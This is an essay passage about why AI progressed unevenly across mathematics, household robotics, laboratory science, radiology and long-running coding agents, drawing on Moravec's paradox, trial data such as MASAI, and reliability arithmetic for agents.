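Much of the disappointment with driverless cars came from assuming that driving must be easy because most adults can do it. Roboticists had reason to doubt this long before 2018. Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec later recalled that early reasoning programs performed about as well and as fast as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

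### Moravec's explanation

Moravec explained the paradox through evolution. Animals have had to see, move and avoid danger for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection gave them large brain regions that do this without conscious effort. He estimated that abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. Proving a theorem feels harder than crossing a cluttered room because our brains are much less equipped for it.

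If Moravec is right, a machine needs much more computing power to match humans at seeing and moving than at reasoning. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, compared the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates and expected that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade would make reptile-like machines possible. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 100 trillion instructions a second, and that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s.

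The hardware Moravec predicted arrived roughly on schedule. Tesla's Hardware 3 performs about 144 trillion operations a second and still can't drive a car unsupervised. Those operations are simpler than the instructions Moravec counted, so the comparison is loose. But either his estimate of the computing power needed was too low, or the car lacked something besides computing power.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied the paradox to driving in 2023, after losing a series of bets on how soon robotaxis would spread. He wrote that people treat driving as an easy problem that AI should solve many years before software engineering, though nobody really knows this. He argued that because people evolved to be excellent at perceiving the world and reacting quickly, driving could easily be as hard for a machine as an engineer's or a scientist's job, or harder. He denied that this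 was an after-the-fact excuse, saying that the belief that science is clearly hard and perception probably easy had gone out of fashion well before 2016.

Mathematics and housework are a good test of Moravec's paradox because very few people can prove an important new theorem, while nearly every adult can put away the dishes in a stranger's kitchen.

### Mathematics in 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a particular function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

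Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language for mathematical arguments in which a computer can check every step. This is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

Volunteers confirmed the proof in about a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what they checked:

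1. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof of their own that they cannot accept a false one, assuming the usual set theory.

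None of these steps required anyone to understand the argument, and so far nobody can read it in full. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a prose version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous of many problems to be resolved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the years 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four.

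Many of these attempts are cheap. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. A result took about three hours of computing on average, which the paper prices very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost the same, OpenAI paid roughly $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which it got a result. Outsiders can use much the same method, which *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes as pasting an open problem into a chatbot, adding some encouragement and waiting an hour or two.

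The model produced nothing publishable on nine in ten problems, and this did no harm. As in the coding example, how often an AI can fail and still be useful depends on how long it takes to check its work compared with doing the job by hand. Here a computer does the checking and the job could take years by hand, so the model can be useful even if nearly every attempt fails.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

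Household robots improved over the same period, but from a much lower starting point. *π0.5* (2025) describes a Physical Intelligence robot model trained on about 400 hours of data from wheeled robots tidying about 100 homes, along with recordings of other robots and material from the web. The company tested it in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots consistently succeeded at putting dishes in a sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer, tasks that took two to five minutes each.

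This was a real advance, because most earlier tests took place in rooms that matched the training data. The homes were new, but the chores were familiar, and the company ran only ten trials of each task in each place. By the reasoning Kalra and Paddock applied to cars, a robot that succeeds in all ten trials could still have a failure rate of one in four.

A year later, Physical Intelligence's own researchers wrote that earlier robot models, while much improved, could not do new tasks and often struggled with the ones they had trained on. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report that their next model followed open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen. It also folded a T-shirt using a type of robot for which it had no laundry training data, about as well as expert human operators did by remote control on their first attempts. With a person coaching it step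 by step, it loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, which was new to it.

Other groups have measured how much success falls when conditions change. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) covers real robots in "unseen" settings that differed from training only in the individual robot, the workspace or the objects' positions. *X2Real* (2026) covers simulated tabletop tasks.

| Task | Success in familiar conditions | Success in unfamiliar conditions |
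|---|---|---|
| Sorting three objects into bins (*RhinoVLA Technical Report*) | 58% | 24% |
| Folding a towel (*RhinoVLA Technical Report*) | 67% | 43% |
| Simulated tabletop tasks, one of four models (*X2Real*) | 53.9% | 34.3% |

All four models in the simulated benchmark did worse in unfamiliar conditions. Using a stronger general-purpose AI doesn't remove the difficulty either. In *Robo-Harness K1* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash controlled a simulated household robot with no special training for that environment and succeeded in 53 of 240 attempts (22%).

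Large trials on real robots are rare, and they tend to use simpler tasks. *RDT2* (2026) gave each task 256 trials with a new robot, room, object and wording of the instruction, but one task required only pressing any key on a keyboard, and another required holding an object in the air for three seconds. *SimVLA* (2026) used longer kitchen tasks, such as pouring from a bottle into a mug, and took 2,120 runs to compare several systems. At three minutes a run, that is more than 100 hours of robot time, not including the time a person spends resetting the scene between runs. Each system had only ten trials of each task in a real home.

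Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots people can actually use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". In a 2025 essay, he explained why he doubts that today's humanoid robots will learn dexterity.

Brooks pointed out that companies hope to teach the robots with video of people doing chores, which doesn't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and in an experiment he cites, a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match. Nobody has a large dataset of what hands feel. The robots in *π0.5* work around this with two-fingered grippers and cameras, which are enough for laundry baskets and sinks but probably not for buttons or shoelaces.

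### Does evolution explain the gap?

Mathematics and housework fit Moravec's paradox as an observation. His explanation is the stronger claim that skills that are old in evolutionary terms should be hard for machines and new ones easy. Testing it means looking at old skills that have plenty of recorded examples and new skills that don't.

Recognising objects by sight is one of the oldest skills, and machines became good at it in the 2010s, once researchers had millions of labelled photographs. This was a decade before AI began to settle famous conjectures. Arithmetic is a very recent skill, and computers have always been perfect at it, yet djbinder recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading language models because they couldn't reliably multiply. A task's difficulty depends on the kind of machine and what it learned from, which the evolutionary age of a skill can't account for.

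A rival explanation is that a computer can check a proof and a model can attempt millions of them, while a robot's attempts are slow and break things. Housework is also easy to check, though, since anyone can see whether the dishes are in the sink. The difficulty is in the attempts, because a robot that drops plates needs someone to watch it, which wipes out the time it saves.

Even so, slow attempts can't be the only obstacle. A hundred robots working day and night at three minutes an attempt would make a million attempts in three weeks, if people kept resetting the room for them. But a million attempts in one kitchen mostly teach a robot about that kitchen. Physical Intelligence trained versions of its model on data from 3 to 104 locations, with the same number of examples each time, and performance generally improved with more locations. The version trained on 104 other locations did about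 as well in the test rooms as one trained on data from those rooms. Collecting data in many homes takes more work than repeating a task in one, because someone has to take the robots to each new home.

Computer checking doesn't fully explain AI's progress in mathematics either. Only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof, so the model found most of them without one. It had probably learned much from problems with checkable answers and from centuries of written proofs. A checker also needs an exact statement to check, which people still have to supply or approve. Left to Solve, a website that offers 57,410 open problems to anyone's AI agents, has Lean statements for only 1,939 of them.

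The best evidence for the rival explanation comes from within mathematics. Whether a theorem is true and why it is true are both abstract questions, so Moravec's account gives no reason for AI to do better on one than the other. But a computer can check a proof and can't check whether people will find an explanation illuminating. The Riemann hypothesis now has a certified proof that nobody understands. However, the need for checkable results hasn't limited AI to easy targets. Counterexamples made up only 21% of OpenAI's results, even though a single example that breaks a conjecture is often simple to verify.

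Moravec's account helps explain why some fields have so little data. Skills that evolved long ago are unconscious, so people can't explain how they catch a slipping cup, and nobody has written it down. Mathematicians have to reason slowly and deliberately, and they have published their proofs for more than two thousand years. Housework may therefore be hard for machines mostly because the skills it requires were never recorded, and if so, enough recordings could make it much easier.

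### Laboratory science, where predictions are quick and tests are slow

Biology and chemistry involve both kinds of work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. A researcher who had worked on the subject in Copenhagen said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude, so the credit is in dispute. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does, according to CNN.

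Finding out what the enzymes do requires making them, mixing them with DNA or putting them into cells, and observing the results. The agents can propose a hundred functions in an afternoon, but each proposal still needs an experiment. People can do these experiments with the perception and dexterity that Moravec credited to evolution, but their skill doesn't make the cells grow faster. So progress in a field can be slow even when it doesn't require dexterous machines, because the processes being studied take time.

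The same thing happened with new materials. In November 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME project predicted 2.2 million new crystals and rated about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them.

Protein structure prediction advanced much faster because biologists had already run the experiments. By 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold began to predict the shapes of most proteins accurately, they had spent about 50 years measuring some 170,000 structures. Those measurements provided both training data and a way to check predictions, and neither exists for an enzyme system that nobody has studied.

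### Which explanation fits driving

Brooks's argument about touch doesn't apply to driving, because driving requires only a steering wheel and two pedals, and a robotaxi never has to pick anything up. Cars with lidar also have a sense that humans never evolved.

Quick reactions, which Christiano stressed, turned out to be learnable when practice was easy to get, as in Gigaflow's simulated traffic. Perception was harder, and in both the Tempe and San Francisco crashes the software misjudged what was in front of the car or under it. But Waymo's early imitation network did not have to do any perception, and it still hit parked cars, so the difficulty of perception can't be the main reason for the delay in self-driving.

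The risk and effort of making and checking attempts fit the pattern of AI progress better than Moravec's paradox does. A self-driving car's mistake on a real road can kill someone, so testing requires a safety driver, a simulator or great caution. Checking an ordinary trip is easy, but showing that a car is no deadlier than a human driver takes hundreds of millions of miles. In this respect, developing a self-driving car is more like testing a drug than proving a theorem.

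Christiano was right that nobody knew the order in which machines would master these jobs, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis did arrive before a car that can drive anywhere. His evolutionary explanation fits one part of driving well, guessing what other people are about to do. A driver who sees a child look up from a ball at the kerb slows down without thinking. People have been reading each other's intentions for far longer than they have been driving. Engineers can't safely train cars to read intentions, because simulated pedestrians are only as realistic as the model behind them.

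## Radiology, where AI read scans well and was adopted slowly

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. Reading a scan has few of the features that make driving hard. The image doesn't move, a minute's delay rarely matters, and the computer doesn't have to be small. Hospitals also keep old scans with known diagnoses, so engineers can test a program on thousands of patients' scans without endangering anyone. If AI was also slow to take over radiology, the reason can't be steering, reaction time or small onboard computers.

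### Hinton's advice

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, and that nobody objected.

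The forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* restated Hinton's remark as a testable prediction that deep learning would be able to replace radiologists completely by November 2026, leaving aside any law that requires a human doctor. That date has passed, and radiologists are in short supply. In May 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as now expecting AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient".

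Hinton's remark contained both a forecast about what software could do and career advice, and Gans treats the two separately. The advice follows from the forecast only if hospitals let software work alone as soon as it is good enough, and if reading scans is most of a radiologist's job. Hinton expected fast deployment because he saw the technology succeeding. Piekniewski made the opposite mistake with cars when he concluded from slow deployment that the technology was failing.

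### A thousand authorisations and a shortage of radiologists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, keeps a list of those that use AI. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that the update of 4 September 2026 had 1,614 entries, and that radiology accounted for 135 of the 181 decisions the FDA made in the first half of the year. The radiology total was 1,164 at the end of March, according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*. If three-quarters of the later entries were also for radiology, the total was about 1,230 by the end of June.

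That total overstates how many programs read scans. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, note that an updated version of a device can have its own entry. They also warn that "authorization is not adoption". Some of the software doesn't diagnose anything. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* describes radiologists using AI to decide which scans to read first, improve image quality and help summarise reports.

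There is better data on AI use by radiologists than by hospitals. In her 2025 Works in Progress essay *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Deena Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all in their practice. She also cites a 2025 survey in which only 19% of those who had begun piloting or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

Meanwhile the profession has grown. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were the highest ever. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has about 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business). *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (Issue Number One, May 2026) reported that the workforce could no longer meet the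 demand for scans, and that AI was not helping fast enough because it needed so much oversight and validation.

Radiologists' average pay in 2025 was $520,000 according to Mousa and $571,000 according to Fortune. Mousa's figure is 48% above the 2015 average, but prices rose by about a third over that decade, so the real increase was about a tenth. This still counts against Hinton's advice, because pay should have fallen if software was replacing radiologists.

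### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that AI can help comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). The MASAI trial tested whether software could make most of the second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022 it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to the usual double reading or to reading with AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI group worked:

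1. A commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9. Two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to leave the program's marks on suspicious areas switched off until the end of the reading.
4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. For the riskiest 1% or so, their instructions were to recall unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

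Sixteen radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans they would read. They recalled only 39% of the women in the riskiest group, so they often overruled the software.

| | Reading with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
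| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial did not measure reading time, so the time saved could be more or less than 44%.

The last row shows the trial's main outcome. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, tend to be aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the result in January, after every woman had been followed for two years. Screening with AI caught 338 of the 420 cancers in its group (80.5%), and double reading caught 262 of 355 (73.8%).

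The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but this could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set out to show only that AI was not much worse, meaning less than 20% more interval cancers, and the upper end of the interval is just within that limit. The trial included more than 100,000 women, but only 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group had interval cancers. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 1.2 million women for an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction. Kalra and Paddock found the same difficulty with road deaths.

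In the table, the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been found in that time. Many were probably small tumours that the next screening would have caught, when treatment is harder. Some may never have caused trouble, in which case finding them did harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that haven't yet spread into nearby tissue, which makes it more likely that most of the extra cancers were tumours caught early.

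Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, had software and radiologists read the same women's mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 98% as many as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 93% to 104%). Hinton's forecast about image analysis was therefore nearly right on this one task. Results from routine use also look good, though they were not randomised. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens while radiologists did a third less reading, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

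Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun using AI for screening, and quotes the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, calling the bar to getting started "rather low". But a radiologist still reads every scan, and AI saves labour in Sweden because two radiologists used to read each one. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop.

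### Good scores that stay behind at the first hospital

The MASAI trial tested one program on one make of X-ray machine in one country. Its result may not hold elsewhere, because medical software often does worse in new places. Mousa describes a program that was trained to spot pneumonia on one hospital's chest X-rays and performed substantially worse at another hospital. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. Of the 2024 programs whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one.

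Careless testing causes only some of the drop. Hospitals also use different scanners and record their data differently, and developers tend to train on clean images with an undisputed diagnosis, which are the cases doctors already find easy. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding, because the metal leaves bright streaks on the scan. This is another long-tail problem, since any radiologist knows what staples look like, but a program that has rarely encountered them can judge only by the streaks.

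Adding a doctor doesn't always correct the software's errors. In the 1990s companies sold an earlier kind of software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, and it did well in trials. But in a later study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 American clinics, doctors at the seven clinics that had adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. A 2004 experiment suggests one reason. Breast specialists who read films with the computer's marks caught barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without the marks caught 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the computer had missed, so the doctors had apparently taken a lack of marks to mean the film was clean.

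Vasquez's long glances away from the road in Tempe had a similar cause. MASAI's radiologists were instructed to switch on the marks only at the end, which may have protected them from the same habit, though they could see the risk score throughout.

### One finding at a time

Most radiology AI programs look for a single finding in a single type of image, such as rib fractures on a chest CT. A radiologist who wanted AI help with a day's work would need dozens of them. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the programs but a minority of the scans that American hospitals perform. Rarer conditions have fewer labelled examples, so fewer companies build programs for them.

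Broader models are arriving slowly. In a review of 1,016 FDA authorisations up to December 2024, researchers found no large language models, according to IntuitionLabs, which also reports that the FDA cleared a triage product built on a broad foundation model in 2026. Hospitals are therefore mostly choosing between products well behind what AI laboratories can build. Mousa blames this partly on a rule that companies must seek new approval whenever they retrain a model. The FDA had already loosened that rule in December 2024, with guidance that lets companies get planned updates approved in advance, but only about 10% of devices cleared in 2025 came with such a plan.

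The FDA also sets a stricter standard for software that works alone than for software that assists a doctor. The maker of an assistive program only has to show that it matches products already on sale. A program that works alone also has to reject any image outside its competence. IDx-DR, one of the few that have met this standard, checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic damage. It can be used only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with this damage, and it needs two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If the focus is poor or the pupils are too small, it stops and refers the patient to an eye specialist.

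In driving terms, this is an operational design domain with its own fallback, which SAE requires at Level 4. The fallback is much easier here, because the patient makes another appointment if IDx-DR can't give a result, whereas a Waymo that couldn't continue near the Golden Gate Bridge was stopped in a freeway lane.

### Who pays, and who gets sued

American hospitals have little financial reason to let software read scans alone. By mid-2024, Medicare, the government insurer for older people, had set a payment for only about ten AI devices. Payment seems to matter a great deal to hospitals, and can matter more than good evidence. Medicare began paying an extra $7 per screening for the older mammogram software in 2001, and by 2010 the software was used on about 74% of American mammograms. It did so little good that Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

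Malpractice insurance also discourages the use of AI without a doctor's review. Wrong or missed diagnoses account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers now commonly cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed. Mousa explains that insurers fear a single faulty program could harm many patients at once. The same kind of risk is why one crash could ground all of Cruise's cars. The maker of IDx-DR addresses this concern by promising to compensate clinics for the software's mistakes if the clinics follow the FDA's conditions.

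Ben West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, gives these rules far more weight than Mousa does. He checked ten radiology products that an AI had picked at random. Patients could not legally use any of them without a doctor, and only one had a billing code, which hospitals could use only alongside human work. He concludes that radiologists have kept their jobs because the law, the billing system and insurers protect them, and that most workers have no such protection.

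A commenter called titotal replied that the software may be illegal to use alone partly because it doesn't work well enough yet. The FDA's demand that a program recognise its own limits supports this, because most programs would fail that test. The thin evidence behind the products supports it too. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers could find registered forward-looking trials for only 0.3% of cleared radiology tools, about three in all. But titotal's point doesn't explain the billing rules, which would keep a hospital from being paid for even a perfect program.

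Some hospital managers side with West. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him but argues that replacement would move the risk onto patients. Others doubt that the savings are worth a fight with the regulator. A radiology chief named Brunner pointed out in AuntMinnie's *ARRS* that radiology labour makes up less than 1% of Los Angeles County's $9.2 billion health budget. Replacing every radiologist there would save under $92 million a year, while the county expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years.

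I think West is right about AI working alone, and Mousa is right about AI that assists radiologists. Half of radiologists don't use even the assistive tools. Rules can't explain that, since many such tools are legal. Poor results at new hospitals and each product's narrow scope are better explanations.

### Why radiologists got busier

Mousa's other two causes, the rest of radiologists' work and the demand for scans, explain why radiologists kept their jobs but not why hospitals were slow to use AI to read scans. A shortage of radiologists should have sped up adoption.

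A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and reviewing requests. If software did all the interpreting instantly, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many patients, because the other 64% of the work would remain. A 44% cut in reading, as in MASAI, would free 16% of the working day. A reader of the essay objected that many radiologists now work from home and do almost nothing but read scans, and for them the gain would be much larger.

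Even a 56% gain might not leave any radiologists without work. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive on ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive on CT, but nobody lost their job. Doctors got their results in half the time and ordered more scans. American imaging per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, enough to offset a 56% gain.

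In a 2025 post that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that he knew of no identified task at which radiologists beat AI, yet the number of radiologists was growing. He suspects that a job is more than a bundle of separate tasks. The results from unfamiliar hospitals suggest that he overestimated the software, but that would not undermine his point about jobs.

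### What radiology shares with driving

In both radiology and self-driving, software does worse in unfamiliar conditions, and showing that it is safe takes large numbers of real cases. The MASAI trial took almost five years from its first patient to its final result to test one use of one product, and by then the version tested was years old. Liability and misplaced trust in the software are also problems in both fields.

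AI has a much lower standard to meet in radiology than in driving. Double reading in MASAI missed about a quarter of the cancers found within two years, although some of those had probably not been visible at the screening. A program can match that with less than 90% reliability, while a car has to match human drivers, who travel 100 million miles for each death. A program can also practice on archived scans, where its mistakes hurt nobody and engineers can check every answer against what doctors eventually found.

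Those advantages let AI match radiologists on some tests years before any car could drive itself across a city. In 2017, CheXNet, a program that ran on an ordinary graphics card, beat a panel of radiologists at detecting pneumonia. The same advantages did much less to get AI used in hospitals, where the remaining obstacles were proof, payment and responsibility. Robotaxis also face the obstacles of proof and responsibility, but passengers pay for their own rides, so Waymo has never needed a billing code to get paid.

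## AI agents that work for hours or days

A radiology program gives its answer to a doctor, who decides what to do next, but an AI agent decides for itself. It is a language model connected to tools that let it do things like search a company's files or run code. It chooses an action, reads the result, and chooses another until the job is done. Programmers now leave agents running for hours, and nobody checks most of the steps. If other fields are going to repeat driving's slow progress from demonstration to dependable product, it should happen with agents, because people want to use them without watching, as Waymo's passengers use a car.

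### Karpathy and Patel on the march of nines

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), Patel asked Karpathy why self-driving had taken ten years, and Karpathy replied that it wasn't finished. He said a Carnegie Mellon truck was already driving itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014, a friend at Waymo gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto, and he thought the product was very close. In his five years at Tesla, the team got through "maybe three nines or two nines" of reliability, and he came away "very unimpressed by demos".

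Karpathy expects a similar delay wherever failure can do great harm, and he thinks this includes production software, the code that real customers depend on. One mistake there can open a security hole and leak the personal details of hundreds of millions of people, and he said "it's almost unbounded how terrible something could be". He expected agents to take about a decade to become as useful as a hired employee or intern, an estimate he described as an intuition from about 15 years in AI.

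Patel's first point supports Karpathy's view. He said a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. (At 12,000 miles a year, it would be 33 years.) A coding agent would get through seven years' worth of work much sooner. For example, 1,000 agents working at human speed would do seven working years, about 14,000 hours, in 14 hours. If each made one serious mistake per seven working years, together they would make one about every 14 hours.

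He then gave three reasons why agents might spread faster than cars:

- Much of the decade went into reliable perception and enough common sense to handle something slightly unfamiliar. Pretrained models already provide these, so moving an agent into a new field may be like moving a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.
- A car has to react quickly, which keeps its model small. Most office work can wait for a bigger model.
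- Each new robotaxi requires a new car, while another copy of a model costs only what it takes to run.

Karpathy largely accepted the last two and said "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". He doubted the first because language models still make mistakes and have gaps that somebody has to fill. He also expected agents to have their own versions of self-driving's legal and insurance problems, hidden remote operators, and protesters who disable robotaxis by putting traffic cones on them.

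The history of self-driving supports Patel on model size, because cars ran much smaller models than chatbots do. It supports him less on perception, since Waymo's early imitation network hit parked cars even though it didn't have to do any perception. Copies of an AI agent aren't always cheap to run, either. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up bills of up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

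Christiano had answered the reliability argument in a 2023 post that also discussed his lost bets. He thought people were reading too much into one example. Driving is unusual even among human jobs, he wrote, because most of it is easy and what matters is avoiding mistakes in the rare dangerous moments. Software engineers write tests and think about their code, and they don't have to make a long series of snap judgements with no chance to check them. He conceded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is larger than it looks from outside, and he expected the same gap throughout machine learning.

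Christiano was writing about mistakes an engineer can catch before they matter, and Karpathy about mistakes that reach customers. So they disagree mostly about how many mistakes reach customers.

### How mistakes add up over a long job

Suppose a job takes *n* steps, each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is

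(1 − ε)ⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 100-step job 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the time. Now suppose that tests, or the agent's own second look, catch and repair a share *c* of the mistakes. Then each step leaves a lasting mistake with probability ε(1 − *c*), and the chance of success is

(1 − ε(1 − c))ⁿ

If the checks catch nine mistakes in ten, the 100-step job succeeds 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%, of the time.

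| Steps in the job | No mistakes repaired | 90% repaired | 99% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

The middle row illustrates Christiano's point, since ordinary checking turns a poor agent into a useful one. But to succeed as often, a job ten times as long needs another nine of reliability, from either the agent or the checks. Real checks can also catch far fewer than 90% of mistakes. Anthropic's automated code reviewer caught only a third of old bugs, and at that rate the 100-step job would succeed 51% of the time. Those bugs had already got past the company's other checks, though, so they were probably harder to spot than most.

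OpenAI's records of its staff's work provide a rough test of the formula. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its researchers use coding agents, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help. If mistakes arrived at a constant rate, doubling a task's length would square its success rate.

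| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 4 to 8 hours, as the formula predicts | 5% | 21% |

Agents did much better on the longer tasks than the formula predicts. They may repair more of their mistakes on long jobs, or researchers may hand over only the long jobs that look suitable. Failure may also depend more on the kind of task than on its length. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

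### Does an agent fail at the same things every time?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* supports the last explanation. METR runs an agent six times on each test task, so it can measure the agent's consistency as well as its success rate. Of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

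If each attempt at a task in the mixed third had a 50% chance of success, the agent would succeed half the time overall, and two attempts at the same task would have the same result five times in six. Trying again would help only with the mixed third, so even with unlimited attempts and a perfect way of recognising success, the agent would complete only two-thirds of the tasks.

Consistent failures are easier to manage than intermittent ones. After a few attempts, a manager learns not to give the agent that kind of job, much as Waymo keeps its cars off roads they can't handle. But a manager has no warning when the agent fails at a job it has done before. A product that people can leave alone therefore needs few jobs with mixed results more than it needs a high average success rate. The average doesn't show how many jobs have mixed results.

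### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, not how long the agent runs. METR finds the horizon in four steps:

1. It pays experienced people to do each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
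2. It runs the agent on the same tasks and scores the results automatically.
3. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line, to show how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people who do them start with no background on the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire, not by someone who knows the code.

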